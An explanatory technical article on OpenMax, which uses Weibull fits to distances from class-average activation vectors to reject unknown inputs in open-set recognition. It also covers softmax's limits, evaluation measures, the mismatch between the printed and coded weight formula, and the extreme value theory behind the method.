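# OpenMax and Weibull tail-fitting for open-set recognition, from images to text and other data

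## Why a classifier needs a way to say "unknown"

OpenMax lets a trained neural network reject an input as belonging to none of the classes it was trained on. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced it for image recognition as a replacement for softmax, the calculation that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. For each class, OpenMax measures how far the training examples lie from the class average. It fits a Weibull distribution (a statistical curve suited to unusually large values) to the largest of those distances, then uses the fit to shift part of the top-ranked classes' scores to an extra "unknown" class. The network needs no retraining. Researchers have since applied OpenMax to documents, users' requests to software assistants, sound, body signals and network traffic, many of them only as a baseline for a newer method.

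The need for such a method comes from the way softmax works. Take a network trained to tell cats, dogs, horses and cows apart. For each picture it produces four raw scores, or logits, one per class. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

P(class j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + e^(v_3) + e^(v_4))

Here v_j is the logit of class j. The four probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and one of the four animals always comes out on top. Some illustrative numbers:

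| Picture | Cat | Dog | Horse | Cow | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 (dog) |
| A teapot | −3 | 0 | −4 | −5 | 0.93 (dog) |
| A cat and a dog together | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 (cat and dog tied) |

The teapot's logits are each 5 lower than the dog's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both, so the classifier gives the teapot the same 93% probability of being a dog.

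The simplest remedy is to reject any input whose highest softmax probability falls below a threshold, a rule called maximum softmax probability (MSP). With a threshold of 0.5, MSP wrongly accepts the teapot and wrongly rejects the picture of the cat and the dog. MSP rejects an input when the classifier is unsure which of the known classes (the classes in the training data) it belongs to, but the classifier can still be confident about an object from an unknown class.

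Bendale and Boult make the same distinction between rejecting uncertain predictions and rejecting unknown classes, and they report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce the low probabilities that MSP relies on. They also point to "fooling" images, which other researchers had generated by computer to score highly for some class. People see nothing recognisable in most of them, yet networks classify them with near certainty. An image can get such a score by lowering the other classes' logits, which shrinks the softmax denominator without making the image look any more like the target class. Fooling images are a somewhat special case because they were designed to deceive the network, so they don't show how often softmax fails on ordinary photographs.

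Thresholding MSP is a weak method, but it does help. Bendale and Boult tested on 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. Their counts imply that the best threshold gave about 6,400 more correct decisions than the same network without one. A replacement for MSP therefore has to do better than thresholding.

### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

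In a closed-set task, every test input belongs to a known class. In open-set recognition, some inputs do not, so the system has to assign inputs from known classes to the right class and reject the rest. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. They distinguish it from the older idea of a classifier with a reject option, which declines to answer when two known classes are about equally likely. A classifier trained on cats and dogs could use the reject option for a picture showing both, but it needs open-set recognition to reject a picture of a teapot.

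Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not the system also classifies the inputs it accepts. It overlaps a good deal with open-set recognition, and the same score can often be used for both, but the two tasks can require opposite answers. Suppose we trained the four-animal network on photographs. A pencil sketch of a dog comes from a different source, so an out-of-distribution detector might rightly flag it, while an open-set recogniser should probably still label it "dog". A photograph of a fox, taken with the same camera in the same field, belongs to an unknown class, although little else about it is new.

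Training the network on a fifth class called "other", made up of pictures of other things, works for the unwanted inputs that somebody thought of in advance. The remaining inputs have nothing in common except that they are not cats, dogs, horses or cows, and no collection covers them all. Researchers face a similar difficulty when they test open-set recognition. They cannot test on classes that nobody has examples of, so they leave some of a dataset's classes out of training and include them in the test. Their results therefore depend partly on which classes they left out.

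### Open space risk and openness

Scheirer and colleagues describe what goes wrong in the teapot case in geometrical terms. Each input is a point in a space of measurements, and the training examples occupy some region of it. Open space is everything far from that region. Open space risk is the risk of giving a known label to points out there, where the training data offer no grounds for any label. For a single class, let f(x) equal 1 where the classifier assigns the class to the point x, and 0 elsewhere. Then

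R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where O is the open space and S is a very large ball that contains both O and the training examples. In words, the formula gives the share of the labelled volume that lies in open space.

For many standard classifiers this share is close to 1. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest gap between them, and labels everything on one side as positive, however far away. If the training data sit inside a ball of radius r and S has radius R, the risk in d dimensions is about 1 − (r/R)^d. If R is ten times r, the risk is already 99.9% in three dimensions. Bendale and Boult make a similar point about softmax. If the largest logit increases enough, its class stays ranked first whatever happens to the rest of the activation vector (the list of all the logits for one input).

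A classifier that rejected every input would label no open space, but it would be useless. The formal goal of open-set recognition is therefore to find a function that minimises open space risk plus a weighted measure of the errors on the training data. This definition does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space, and Scheirer and colleagues present their ratio as only one of several possible formulas. Bendale and Boult had to choose both, and they measured distance between activation vectors rather than pixels.

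Openness describes the test and not the classifier. The notation that later text researchers use comes from Prakhya, Venkataram and Kalita (2017), in *Open Set Text Classification using Convolutional Neural Networks*:

openness = 1 − √(2·C_T / (C_R + C_E))

C_T is the number of classes in training, C_R the number the system should recognise, and C_E the number in the test. If a system trains on 10 classes, should recognise those 10, and is tested on 20, openness is 1 − √(20/30), or about 18%. Openness is zero when all three numbers are equal, which is the closed-set case. The square root makes openness rise gradually as the number of test classes grows.

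Openness values from different papers are not always comparable, because authors can count C_R differently. Scheirer and colleagues report 42% for an experiment with 30 training classes and 88 test classes. The formula gives 42% if all 88 count as classes to recognise, but 29% if only the 30 training classes do. For many later experiments, researchers instead report the known-class ratio, the share of a dataset's classes that appear in training (50% in the example with 10 and 20 classes). Both figures depend only on the number of classes. As Prakhya and colleagues remark, openness does not measure the open space itself. A test with foxes and wolves as the unknown classes has the same openness as one with teapots and lorries, but it is surely much harder for a network trained on dogs.

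### What the measures count

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be used in open-set tests if "unknown" counts as one more class, but it then depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that finds only 1 of 100 positive examples but correctly rejects all 100,000 negative ones, for an accuracy of 99.9%. Similarly, if three quarters of the inputs in a test come from unknown classes, a system that rejects everything scores 75%.

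The F-measure, or F1, avoids this problem. Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, recall is the share of actual positives that the system finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The classifier that almost always refuses has perfect precision but a recall of 1%, so its F1 is about 0.02. The formula leaves out correct rejections, so having many easy negatives cannot inflate the score.

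F1 scores from different papers can measure different things, because papers may count errors differently. Bendale and Boult count an unknown input that the system accepts as a false negative, and a wrong answer on a known-class image as a false positive. Prakhya and colleagues call the accepted unknown a false positive and a rejected known input a false negative. Swapping the names does not by itself change F1, which treats the two kinds of error alike. But the four outcomes that Prakhya and colleagues define do not include a known input assigned to the wrong known class, such as a dog labelled as a cat, which Bendale and Boult count as an error.

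Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, usually including "unknown", so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The unknown class makes up a fifth of the average when there are four known classes, but less than a hundredth when there are 100. A system with many known classes can therefore be bad at rejecting unknown inputs and still have a respectable macro F1, so it helps to check the F1 for the unknown class separately.

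AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known-class input gets a higher "known" score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But a working system needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how hard it is to find a good one without examples of the unknown classes. It also doesn't measure whether the system labels accepted inputs correctly, so a network that called every dog a cat could still have an AUROC of 1.

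### From failing recognisers to OpenMax

The Weibull distribution entered this field through extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (Sagar, Subhash and colleagues, 2024) traces the theory to Leonard Tippett, who studied the strength of thread at the British Cotton Industry Research Association. A thread breaks where its weakest fibre breaks, so Tippett needed the distribution of the minimum strength rather than the average. He and the statistician R. A. Fisher found that under fairly general conditions the extremes of large samples follow one of three families of curves, including the Weibull. Similarly, averages tend towards the bell curve whatever the individual values look like. Sagar and colleagues caution that the results describe what happens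 as samples grow without limit, and may be inaccurate for very small ones.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010), in *Meta-Recognition*, used the theory to predict when a recognition system has failed. Such a system might compare a new face with a gallery of stored faces and give each a similarity score. At most one score comes from the right person, which is too little data to model correct matches, but hundreds come from wrong matches, and those can be modelled. The procedure takes the highest scores, sets the top one aside, and fits a Weibull distribution to the rest. If the top score lies far outside the fitted distribution, it is probably a true match. If it fits the distribution, the system has probably failed, perhaps because the person is not in the gallery.

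On one face recogniser, with 1,204 trials, the prediction was wrong about 10% of the time at the setting where both kinds of error are equally common, compared with about 20% for a plain threshold on the top score. The comparison slightly favours the method, because the 10% comes from the best of the tail sizes that Scheirer and colleagues tried (the tail size is the number of extreme values used in the fit). They report that the choice matters a great deal and that the best value grows with the gallery. They also obtained useful predictions for fingerprints, object recognition and image retrieval, so the idea did not depend on one system.

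Meta-recognition assesses an answer after the classifier has given it. Scheirer and colleagues first tried to build rejection into the classifier itself with the 1-vs-set machine, published in 2013. It adds a second flat boundary parallel to that of a linear SVM, so that the positive region is a slab instead of half of all space. The slab is still infinitely long, and the method works only with flat boundaries. In 2014, *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* presented the Weibull-calibrated support vector machine, or W-SVM. The paper also set the condition that the probability of belonging to a class should fall as a point moves away from the known data towards open space. The W-SVM combines a one-class SVM, trained on examples of a single class, with binary SVMs that separate classes from each other, and uses Weibull fits to turn their scores into probabilities.

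W-SVM uses the Weibull distribution quite differently from meta-recognition. Meta-recognition fits a new Weibull curve for every input to describe wrong matches. W-SVM also fits a curve to each class's own training examples, once and in advance, to estimate where that class ends. OpenMax estimates class boundaries in the same way, but Bendale and Boult replaced the SVM's score with the distance between an input's activation vector and the class average, so anyone with the training data could add the calculation to an already trained network.

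## How OpenMax computes the probability of an unknown class

OpenMax fits Weibull distributions to the largest distances between training examples' activation vectors and the average for their class, called the mean activation vector. It is often described, incorrectly, as fitting a Weibull distribution to the network's logits. OpenMax changes logits only when classifying a new input, when it revises the α highest by amounts that depend on the fitted distributions. Miller (2021), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, accordingly calls OpenMax the first distance-based approach, with each known class modelled as a single cluster.

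The confusion may come partly from the notation. Bendale and Boult write v_j(x) for the logit of class j, then use the same symbol in their first algorithm for the quantity they average. Read literally, the algorithm averages one logit per example. Their released files show that they averaged all the logits. For one class of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which they tested the method, the average contains all 1,000 logits for each of ten crops of the image.

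A later method, *MetaMax* (Lyu, 2023), does fit the Weibull distribution to logits. For each class, it fits a curve to the highest logits among the classes that did not come first, which is closer to the original meta-recognition procedure. Bendale and Boult considered fitting each class's scores directly but decided against it. Fooling images get very high scores without being near the training data, so a model of the scores alone would not limit open space risk. They also ruled out softmax probabilities, because softmax has already rescaled the scores.

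### Fitting a Weibull curve to each class

The fitting happens once, after training, and uses only the training examples that the network classifies correctly. For one ImageNet class in Bendale and Boult's released data, the network classified 1,224 of 1,300 images correctly, so the fit excludes the other 76. Leaving them out probably makes the fit stricter, since misclassified images tend to be unusual members of their class.

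The next step is to average the activation vectors of the remaining examples:

μ_j = (1/n_j) · Σ v(x)

Here v(x) is the activation vector of example x, and the sum runs over the n_j correctly classified examples of class j. In the four-animal network, the mean activation vector for dogs contains the average cat, dog, horse and cow logits of the correctly classified dog pictures.

OpenMax then measures the distance from each of these examples to μ_j and passes the η largest distances to a function called FitHigh. The function belongs to libMR, a software library for meta-recognition. In the documentation, *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, FitHigh carries the label "larger is better", which suits similarity scores. For distances larger is worse, but what matters here is that the function fits the high end of the data. It returns three parameters for each class: a shift τ, a scale λ and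 a shape κ. With these, the fitted curve is

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) for d greater than τ, and 0 otherwise.

F is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that a value drawn from the fitted distribution is no larger than d. The scale λ sets how far the curve stretches, and the shape κ sets how sharply it rises. For example, with τ = 10, λ = 2 and κ = 2, F is 0.22 at a distance of 11, 0.63 at 12 and 0.98 at 14.

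Since the fit uses only the largest distances, F is close to 0 for most members of the class. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest distances per class, so for the class with 1,224 correctly classified images, F = 0.5 corresponds to a distance that only about ten of those images (less than 1%) exceed. They treat F as the estimated probability that an input is an outlier for the class. This is different from the probability that the input belongs to an unknown class, which also depends on how common unknown inputs are and what they look like.

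OpenMax makes a separate Weibull fit for each class, which puts the distances on a common scale from 0 to 1. A single distance limit for all classes would be simpler, and Bendale and Boult had done something similar in earlier work, but there they first trained the distance measure so that distances were comparable between classes. In an ordinary network, pictures of one class may all produce much the same logits while those of another vary widely, so a distance that is normal for the second class would be extreme for the first.

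The ImageNet network processes ten crops of each picture and averages the resulting probabilities. Bendale and Boult therefore treat the crops as separate channels, each with its own class averages and Weibull fits, which makes 10,000 fits for 1,000 classes. They run OpenMax on each crop, then average the ten sets of probabilities. A classifier that produces one activation vector per input needs only one fit per class.

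### The distance measure

For their main experiments, Bendale and Boult used what they describe as a weighted combination of normalised Euclidean distance and cosine distance. They don't give the weights in the paper. In code for a later research paper by Hassen and Chan, which runs OpenMax on top of libMR, shrtCKT, in *OpenNet*, computes it as

d(v, μ) = ‖v − μ‖/200 + (1 − (v · μ)/(‖v‖ ‖μ‖))

The first term is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, divided by 200. The second is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

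Cosine distance ignores the size of the logits. If the average for dogs is (2, 5, 1, 0), in the order cat, dog, horse, cow, then an input with logits (20, 50, 10, 0) has a cosine distance of 0 from it, however unusual such large logits may be. With this distance alone, the region that counts as "close to a dog" would be an infinite cone, and the classifier would again be labelling open space. Bendale and Boult say they included the Euclidean term for this reason. In their comparison, the combined distance performed best, but only marginally better than plain Euclidean distance. Some later work, including *Evidential openmax approach* (2024), uses plain Euclidean distance.

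Either distance can separate the dog from the teapot, which softmax fails to do. If the dog's logits equal the class average, the dog is at distance 0. The teapot's logits, (−3, 0, −4, −5), are at a Euclidean distance of 10 and a combined distance of about 1.31. Nearly all of the 1.31 comes from the angle, because dividing by 200 reduces the Euclidean term to 0.05. Euclidean distances can be far longer with 1,000 logits, so the divisor presumably suits ImageNet better than it suits a network with four classes.

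### From distances to an unknown score

When a new input arrives, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Rank the classes by logit, from highest to lowest.
2. For each of the α highest-ranked classes, measure the distance from the input's activation vector to that class's average, and find F for that distance on that class's Weibull curve.
3. Compute a weight for the class at each rank i from 1 to α: ω_i = 1 − ((α + 1 − i)/α) · F_i(d_i). The remaining classes get a weight of 1.
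4. Multiply every logit by its weight: v̂_i = ω_i · v_i.
5. Add together the amounts removed, to get the score of the unknown class: v̂_0 = Σ v_i(1 − ω_i).
6. Apply softmax to all N + 1 scores, where N is the number of known classes.
7. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

The weight formula in step 3 follows the code and differs from the one printed in the paper, which reverses the effect of distance.

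The fraction in the formula weakens the adjustment at lower ranks. With α = 10, it is 1 for the top class, 0.9 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. This is needed because an ordinary picture of a dog lies far from the average for cats, so a large distance from a lower-ranked class is not evidence that the image belongs to an unknown class. Bendale and Boult expect the distances to give meaningful probabilities only for the top few ranks.

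Steps 4 and 5 move score between classes without changing the total score. The N + 1 probabilities still add up to 1, so the known classes' probabilities now add up to 1 minus the probability of the unknown class. Because the calculation multiplies logits, adding the same constant to all of them can change the resulting probabilities, which never happens with softmax.

Bendale and Boult also considered a simpler rule that rejects an input whenever F for the top class exceeds a fixed limit. They found this limit hard to set because the right value depends on unknown inputs that nobody has seen. OpenMax instead moves score gradually to the unknown class, so the size of the logits still affects the result. Its settings η, α and ε also need tuning, and Bendale and Boult chose them using images outside the test set.

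Step 7 applies the MSP threshold rule to the new probabilities. Bendale and Boult kept this rule because some unknown inputs land close to a class average but produce low scores overall. This can happen when the object is small in the picture or belongs to a class closely related to a known one. The full procedure therefore rejects some inputs for being unlike a known class and others for being uncertain. For out-of-distribution detection, which needs only a ranking of inputs, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch* omits the decision step and returns the output for the unknown class as an outlier score.

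### A worked example

The dog picture from the four-animal classifier had logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat, 1 for horse and 0 for cow. Suppose two networks, trained on different photographs, both produce these logits for some picture, and α is 3. In network A, pictures of dogs usually give logits close to these, so F for the dog class is 0.05. In network B, pictures of dogs usually give rather different logits, so F for the dog class is 0.90. In both networks, the picture's logits are far from the average logits for cats and for horses, so F is 0.95 for each of those classes.

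This comparison requires two networks because, within a single network, identical logits always produce identical distances and therefore the same OpenMax result. For example, OpenMax cannot separate a dog from a teapot if the network gives them the same activation vector.

For the dog class in network A, the weight is 1 − (3/3) × 0.05 = 0.95, which lowers the logit from 5 to 4.75. The weight is 1 − (2/3) × 0.95 = 0.37 for the cat class and 1 − (1/3) × 0.95 = 0.68 for the horse class. The cow class is outside the top three, so its logit stays at 0. The unknown class's logit is the sum of 0.25 from dog, 1.27 from cat and 0.32 from horse, which is 1.83 when the parts are not rounded first. Network B differs only in the dog class, whose weight is 0.10.

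| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Cow | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Softmax probability | 0.930 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.006 | – |
| Network A: weight | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 1 | – |
| Network A: revised score | 4.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Network A: OpenMax probability | 0.911 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Network B: weight | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 1 | – |
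| Network B: revised score | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0 | 6.08 |
| Network B: OpenMax probability | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.985 |

Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.93 in both networks. OpenMax lowers it only to 0.91 in network A, but in network B it gives "unknown" a probability of 0.985 and rejects the picture. The revised scores add up to 8 in both networks, as the original logits do. In network B, "cat" ends up slightly ahead of "dog". Bendale and Boult also report that OpenMax often changes the order of the classes.

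The switch from acceptance to rejection is abrupt, because every point the dog class loses goes to the unknown class. With these logits, "unknown" becomes more probable than "dog" once F for the dog class passes about 0.34. In a class with 1,224 training images and a tail of 20, roughly 13 images would lie beyond the distance where F reaches that value. So for inputs with similar logits, OpenMax begins to reject at distances that about 1% of the correctly classified training images exceed.

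Most of the unknown score in network A comes from the cat and horse classes, even though the picture is a typical dog. This matters more when the lower-ranked classes have high logits. With logits of 5, 4, 4 and 0 and the same F values as in network A, the unknown class gets a probability of 0.30. Under softmax, these logits would mean uncertainty between three animals. OpenMax counts part of that uncertainty as evidence for an unknown class, so its two grounds for rejection are less separate than the list of steps suggests.

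### The weight formula in print and in code

In both the 2015 preprint and the 2016 conference version, Bendale and Boult print the weight as

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · exp(−(‖x − τ_i‖/λ_i)^κ_i)

The exponential here is 1 − F, where F is the Weibull CDF. It shrinks as the distance from the class average grows, so the weight of the top class rises towards 1. As a result, an input far from the average keeps its score, while one close to it loses most of its score. Bendale and Boult describe the opposite in the paper's text, where they scale the Weibull CDF and treat a large distance as a sign of an outlier.

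In the worked example, the printed formula gives the typical dog in network A a probability of 0.59 for "unknown" and only 0.15 for "dog". In network B, where the picture is an outlier, it gives 0.90 for "dog" and about 0.01 for "unknown".

The formula has two smaller problems. Its exponent uses the difference between the input and the shift parameter τ, but according to the text it should use the distance between the input and the class average. Also, the fraction (α − i)/α equals 0 at rank α, so the last of the α classes is not revised, and with α = 1 OpenMax would do nothing. The fraction would match the one in the code if the ranks started from 0 instead of 1, which may explain the discrepancy.

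shrtCKT computes the weight as 1 minus the product of libMR's outlier score and (α + 1 − i)/α. The line that revises the logits in Bendale and Boult's own released code has the same shape: it multiplies each logit by 1 minus the product of the Weibull score and a weight for the rank. That line does not show how they calculated the rank weights, so the evidence for the exact fraction is indirect. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax cut one fooling image's probability of being a baseball from 1.0 to 0.00 and left a real baseball's at 0.94. With the printed formula, a fooling image far from the average would have kept its score, while a typical baseball would have lost most of its own.

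The error also appears in Bendale and Boult's proof that OpenMax limits open space risk, which states that 1 − ω decreases with distance. The printed formula matches this claim, but in the code 1 − ω is the share of a class's score that moves to "unknown" and has to increase with distance.

Programmers who implement OpenMax from the paper have to resolve this for themselves, and their methods differ. Sfeila (2024), in *MeROS*, a software package for open-set recognition, departs from the paper because of its "apparent inconsistencies/errors/typos". Sfeila agrees that a large value of F should lower a class's score, but makes the penalty depend on how far the distance is from the median of the fitted curve in either direction. An input unusually close to the class average then loses nearly as much as one unusually far away. Sfeila reasons that members of a class may typically lie at some distance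 from its average rather than right next to it. This could make sense for a curve fitted to all the distances, but with a curve fitted only to the largest ones, most ordinary members of the class would fall well below the median and be penalised. Sfeila reports an improvement on an audio recognition task but gives no figures.

Even shrtCKT's code differs from the published algorithm in one way. It sets every logit outside the top α to 0, whereas Bendale and Boult leave those logits unchanged. This makes no difference in the worked example, because the cow's logit is already 0. But a logit of −5 would rise to 0, which would give that class a little more probability.

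### Why the distance covers the whole activation vector

OpenMax compares the whole activation vector, rather than only the top logit, with its usual value for the class, because Bendale and Boult see the vector as a record of which classes are related. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for "hammerhead" and also raises the logits for great white sharks, whales and large fish, which share visual features and surroundings with it, while the logits for birds and baseballs stay low. Bendale and Boult hypothesise that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern of this kind, which the mean activation vector represents as a single point.

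Someone generating a fooling image usually tries to raise the probability of one class without reproducing the usual pattern of scores for the others. The image can therefore have a very high "hammerhead" probability without the usual response for other sharks, which places its activation vector far from the average for hammerheads. To avoid rejection by OpenMax, the image would need a high score for the target class and roughly the right relative scores for the other 999. Bendale and Boult hope that any image meeting both conditions would look like a hammerhead to people too.

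Bendale and Boult illustrate the argument with photographs and fooling images for two classes:

| Image | Class with the highest softmax probability | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a baseball | Baseball | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fooling image | Baseball | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Photograph of rocks | Baseball | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Photograph of a hammerhead | Hammerhead | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fooling image | Hammerhead | 0.98 | 0.00 |
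| Photograph of a fish from an unknown class | Hammerhead | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The probabilities for both fooling images drop to zero, while those for the real members of the classes barely change. The effect is smaller for the two photographs from unknown classes. The probability that the rocks are a baseball even rises slightly, although at 0.17 it is low enough for a modest threshold to reject. Six chosen examples cannot establish how often this pattern holds, but they suggest that the related-classes argument is stronger for fooling images than for ordinary photographs of unknown classes.

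The argument extends to some adversarial images, which are real photographs changed too little for people to notice but enough to make the network give the wrong answer. In one example, such changes made the network label a hammerhead as a scuba diver, with a softmax probability of 0.32. The activation vector did not fit the usual pattern for scuba divers, and OpenMax gave "unknown" a probability of 0.49. After a slight blur removed some of the changes, OpenMax identified the hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. But Bendale and Boult expect the method to fail if someone disguises a hammerhead as a great white shark, because the two classes have similar patterns. They left adversarial images out of their experiments because they thought the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they picked.

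Unknown classes cause the same problem even when no one is trying to deceive the network. An image of a shark species missing from the training data will raise the logits for sharks, whales and large fish much as an image of a known shark does. Bendale and Boult say that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones.

Conversely, OpenMax can wrongly reject a picture of a known class when it shows several objects. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "agama", a kind of lizard, but it also shows a jeep. OpenMax rejected "agama", and the highest-scoring class was "jeep" at 0.26. When Bendale and Boult cropped the picture around each object, OpenMax accepted both crops under the right labels. The activation vector for the whole picture mixed two patterns and fitted neither. For the same reason, OpenMax could fail on the photograph of a cat and a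 dog that MSP wrongly rejected in the four-animal example.

Using a single average per class is also a simplification. A shark seen from the side looks very different from one with its jaws open towards the camera, and the average of their logits might resemble neither. Bendale and Boult argue that a network that recognises objects well from any angle should produce similar logits for both views, because the related classes are the same. They accept that several averages per class might work better, for example to separate a baseball on a desk from one in a pitcher's hand. Sfeila offers this as an option, grouping each class's training examples into clusters and measuring the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

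The argument also depends on some classes being related. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related, so a fooling image has to reproduce a detailed pattern of logits. A classifier for ten unrelated topics or commands has only ten logits, and perhaps no two of them regularly rise together. OpenMax can still measure distances in that case, but the pattern it checks contains much less information.

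## What the theory guarantees and what it assumes

Neither of Bendale and Boult's two theoretical arguments for OpenMax fully works. They use extreme value theory to justify the Weibull curve, which is a reasonable way to describe large distances, but the limit theorem doesn't require that particular curve. They also offer a proof that the method limits open space risk, but when some of the logits are negative, OpenMax can accept inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

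### The limit theorem and its three families

Suppose n values come independently from the same distribution, and M_n is the largest of them. M_n tends to drift upwards as n grows, so the theorem concerns a shifted and rescaled version, (M_n − a_n)/b_n. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, give the result, known as the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If there are constants a_n and b_n > 0 for which the rescaled maximum settles down to a limiting distribution, and that limit is not a single fixed value, then the limit must be a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

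G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines which of three families the limit belongs to. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)).

| Shape | Family | Upper tail of the original distribution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | Heavy: very large values remain fairly common | Pareto |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | Light: large values become rare quickly | Exponential |
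| ξ < 0 | Reversed Weibull | Stops at a finite maximum | Uniform |

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026), a review whose topics include anomaly detection, states that most well-known distributions have one.

### When a Weibull curve is justified

OpenMax fits the ordinary Weibull, which starts at a lowest value τ and has no upper limit. The "Weibull" in the theorem is the reversed Weibull, the mirror image of this curve, with a highest value and no lower limit. The ordinary Weibull is a limit for minima. Sagar and colleagues illustrate this with exponentially distributed values, whose maxima approach a Gumbel distribution and whose minima approach a Weibull. The theory would therefore support fitting an ordinary Weibull to the smallest of many distances, since distances can't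 fall below zero, but OpenMax fits it to the largest.

A reversed Weibull could suit the largest distances if they had a finite maximum. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, but Euclidean distance between logits has no such fixed upper bound. Bounded pixel values arguably bound a network's logits too, but that bound may be far above any distance in the training data, and we would learn little from it about the 20 largest. Even a finite maximum doesn't guarantee a reversed Weibull limit, since some bounded distributions have Gumbel limits.

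There is a second mismatch. The theorem describes the maximum of a sample, and each class supplies only one maximum. OpenMax fits its curve to the η largest distances from a single sample. For values above a high threshold u, extreme value theory has a companion result that leads to the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD):

H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where y is the amount by which a value exceeds u. The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution, but σ generally differs. Vignotto and Engelke raise this objection against the extreme value machine (EVM), an open-set classifier that Rudd and colleagues published in 2018. It applies equally to OpenMax.

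The GPD and OpenMax's Weibull curve coincide only when ξ = 0 and the Weibull shape κ = 1, where both become 1 − exp(−y/σ). With any other κ, the Weibull is flexible and may well fit the data, but the threshold theorem does not imply that form.

The shift τ in libMR brings OpenMax a little closer to the threshold approach. If the 20 largest distances for a class all exceed 14, a Weibull curve starting at zero would have to cover a long stretch with no tail data. Shifting lets the curve start near the tail, much as the GPD starts at u, but the curve is still a Weibull rather than a GPD. According to *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, the software stores the transformation because it has to treat new distances in the same way.

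Choosing the wrong family may do less harm than all this suggests. The following table gives the value of H at three excess distances for a heavy, a light and a bounded tail with the same σ:

| Excess over the threshold | ξ = 0.3 | ξ = 0 | ξ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4σ | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1σ | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 3σ | 0.88 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

In the dog example, OpenMax switched from acceptance to rejection at F ≈ 0.34, where the three curves nearly agree. Extreme value theory is most useful for extrapolation, such as estimating a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. Most OpenMax decisions occur at distances that some training examples have reached, so almost any smooth rising curve that fits those examples should give similar decisions. A good experimental result for OpenMax is therefore weak evidence for the extreme value argument.

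### What 20 distances can support

Vignotto and Engelke require, for their own classifier, that the number of tail values k grow without limit as the sample size n grows, while k/n shrinks towards zero. An ImageNet class with 1,224 correctly classified examples and a tail of 20 has a suitably low ratio of 1.6%, but 20 values are few for estimating a curve's shape.

In large samples, the standard error of the GPD's estimated shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. For k = 20 and a true ξ of 0, the standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.44 to 0.44. Twenty distances therefore can't establish whether a class has a heavy, light or bounded tail. Using 80 would halve the standard error, but the tail would then include 6.5% of the class, with some less extreme examples. Engelke and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, because a larger k makes the estimate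 steadier but adds values that the theory may fit less well.

Sagar and colleagues add that convergence is fast if the tail of the original distribution already resembles a GPD, and can be slow otherwise. A tail size that works for one class could therefore be too large or too small for another, even if both have the same number of examples.

A fixed tail size causes a more practical problem when classes are small. If the curve fits well, about 13 of the 20 tail examples lie beyond the rejection point in the dog example, and their share of the class depends heavily on its size:

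| Correctly classified examples | Share in a tail of 20 | Share beyond F = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,224 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 10% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 40% | 26% |
| 25 | 80% | 53% |

With 25 examples, the "tail" is most of the class, and more than half of the examples used for the fit are so far out that OpenMax would reject them if they had logits like the dog's. The Weibull curve might still describe their distances accurately, but a high F would no longer indicate that an input is unusual.

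### Other ways to model the tail

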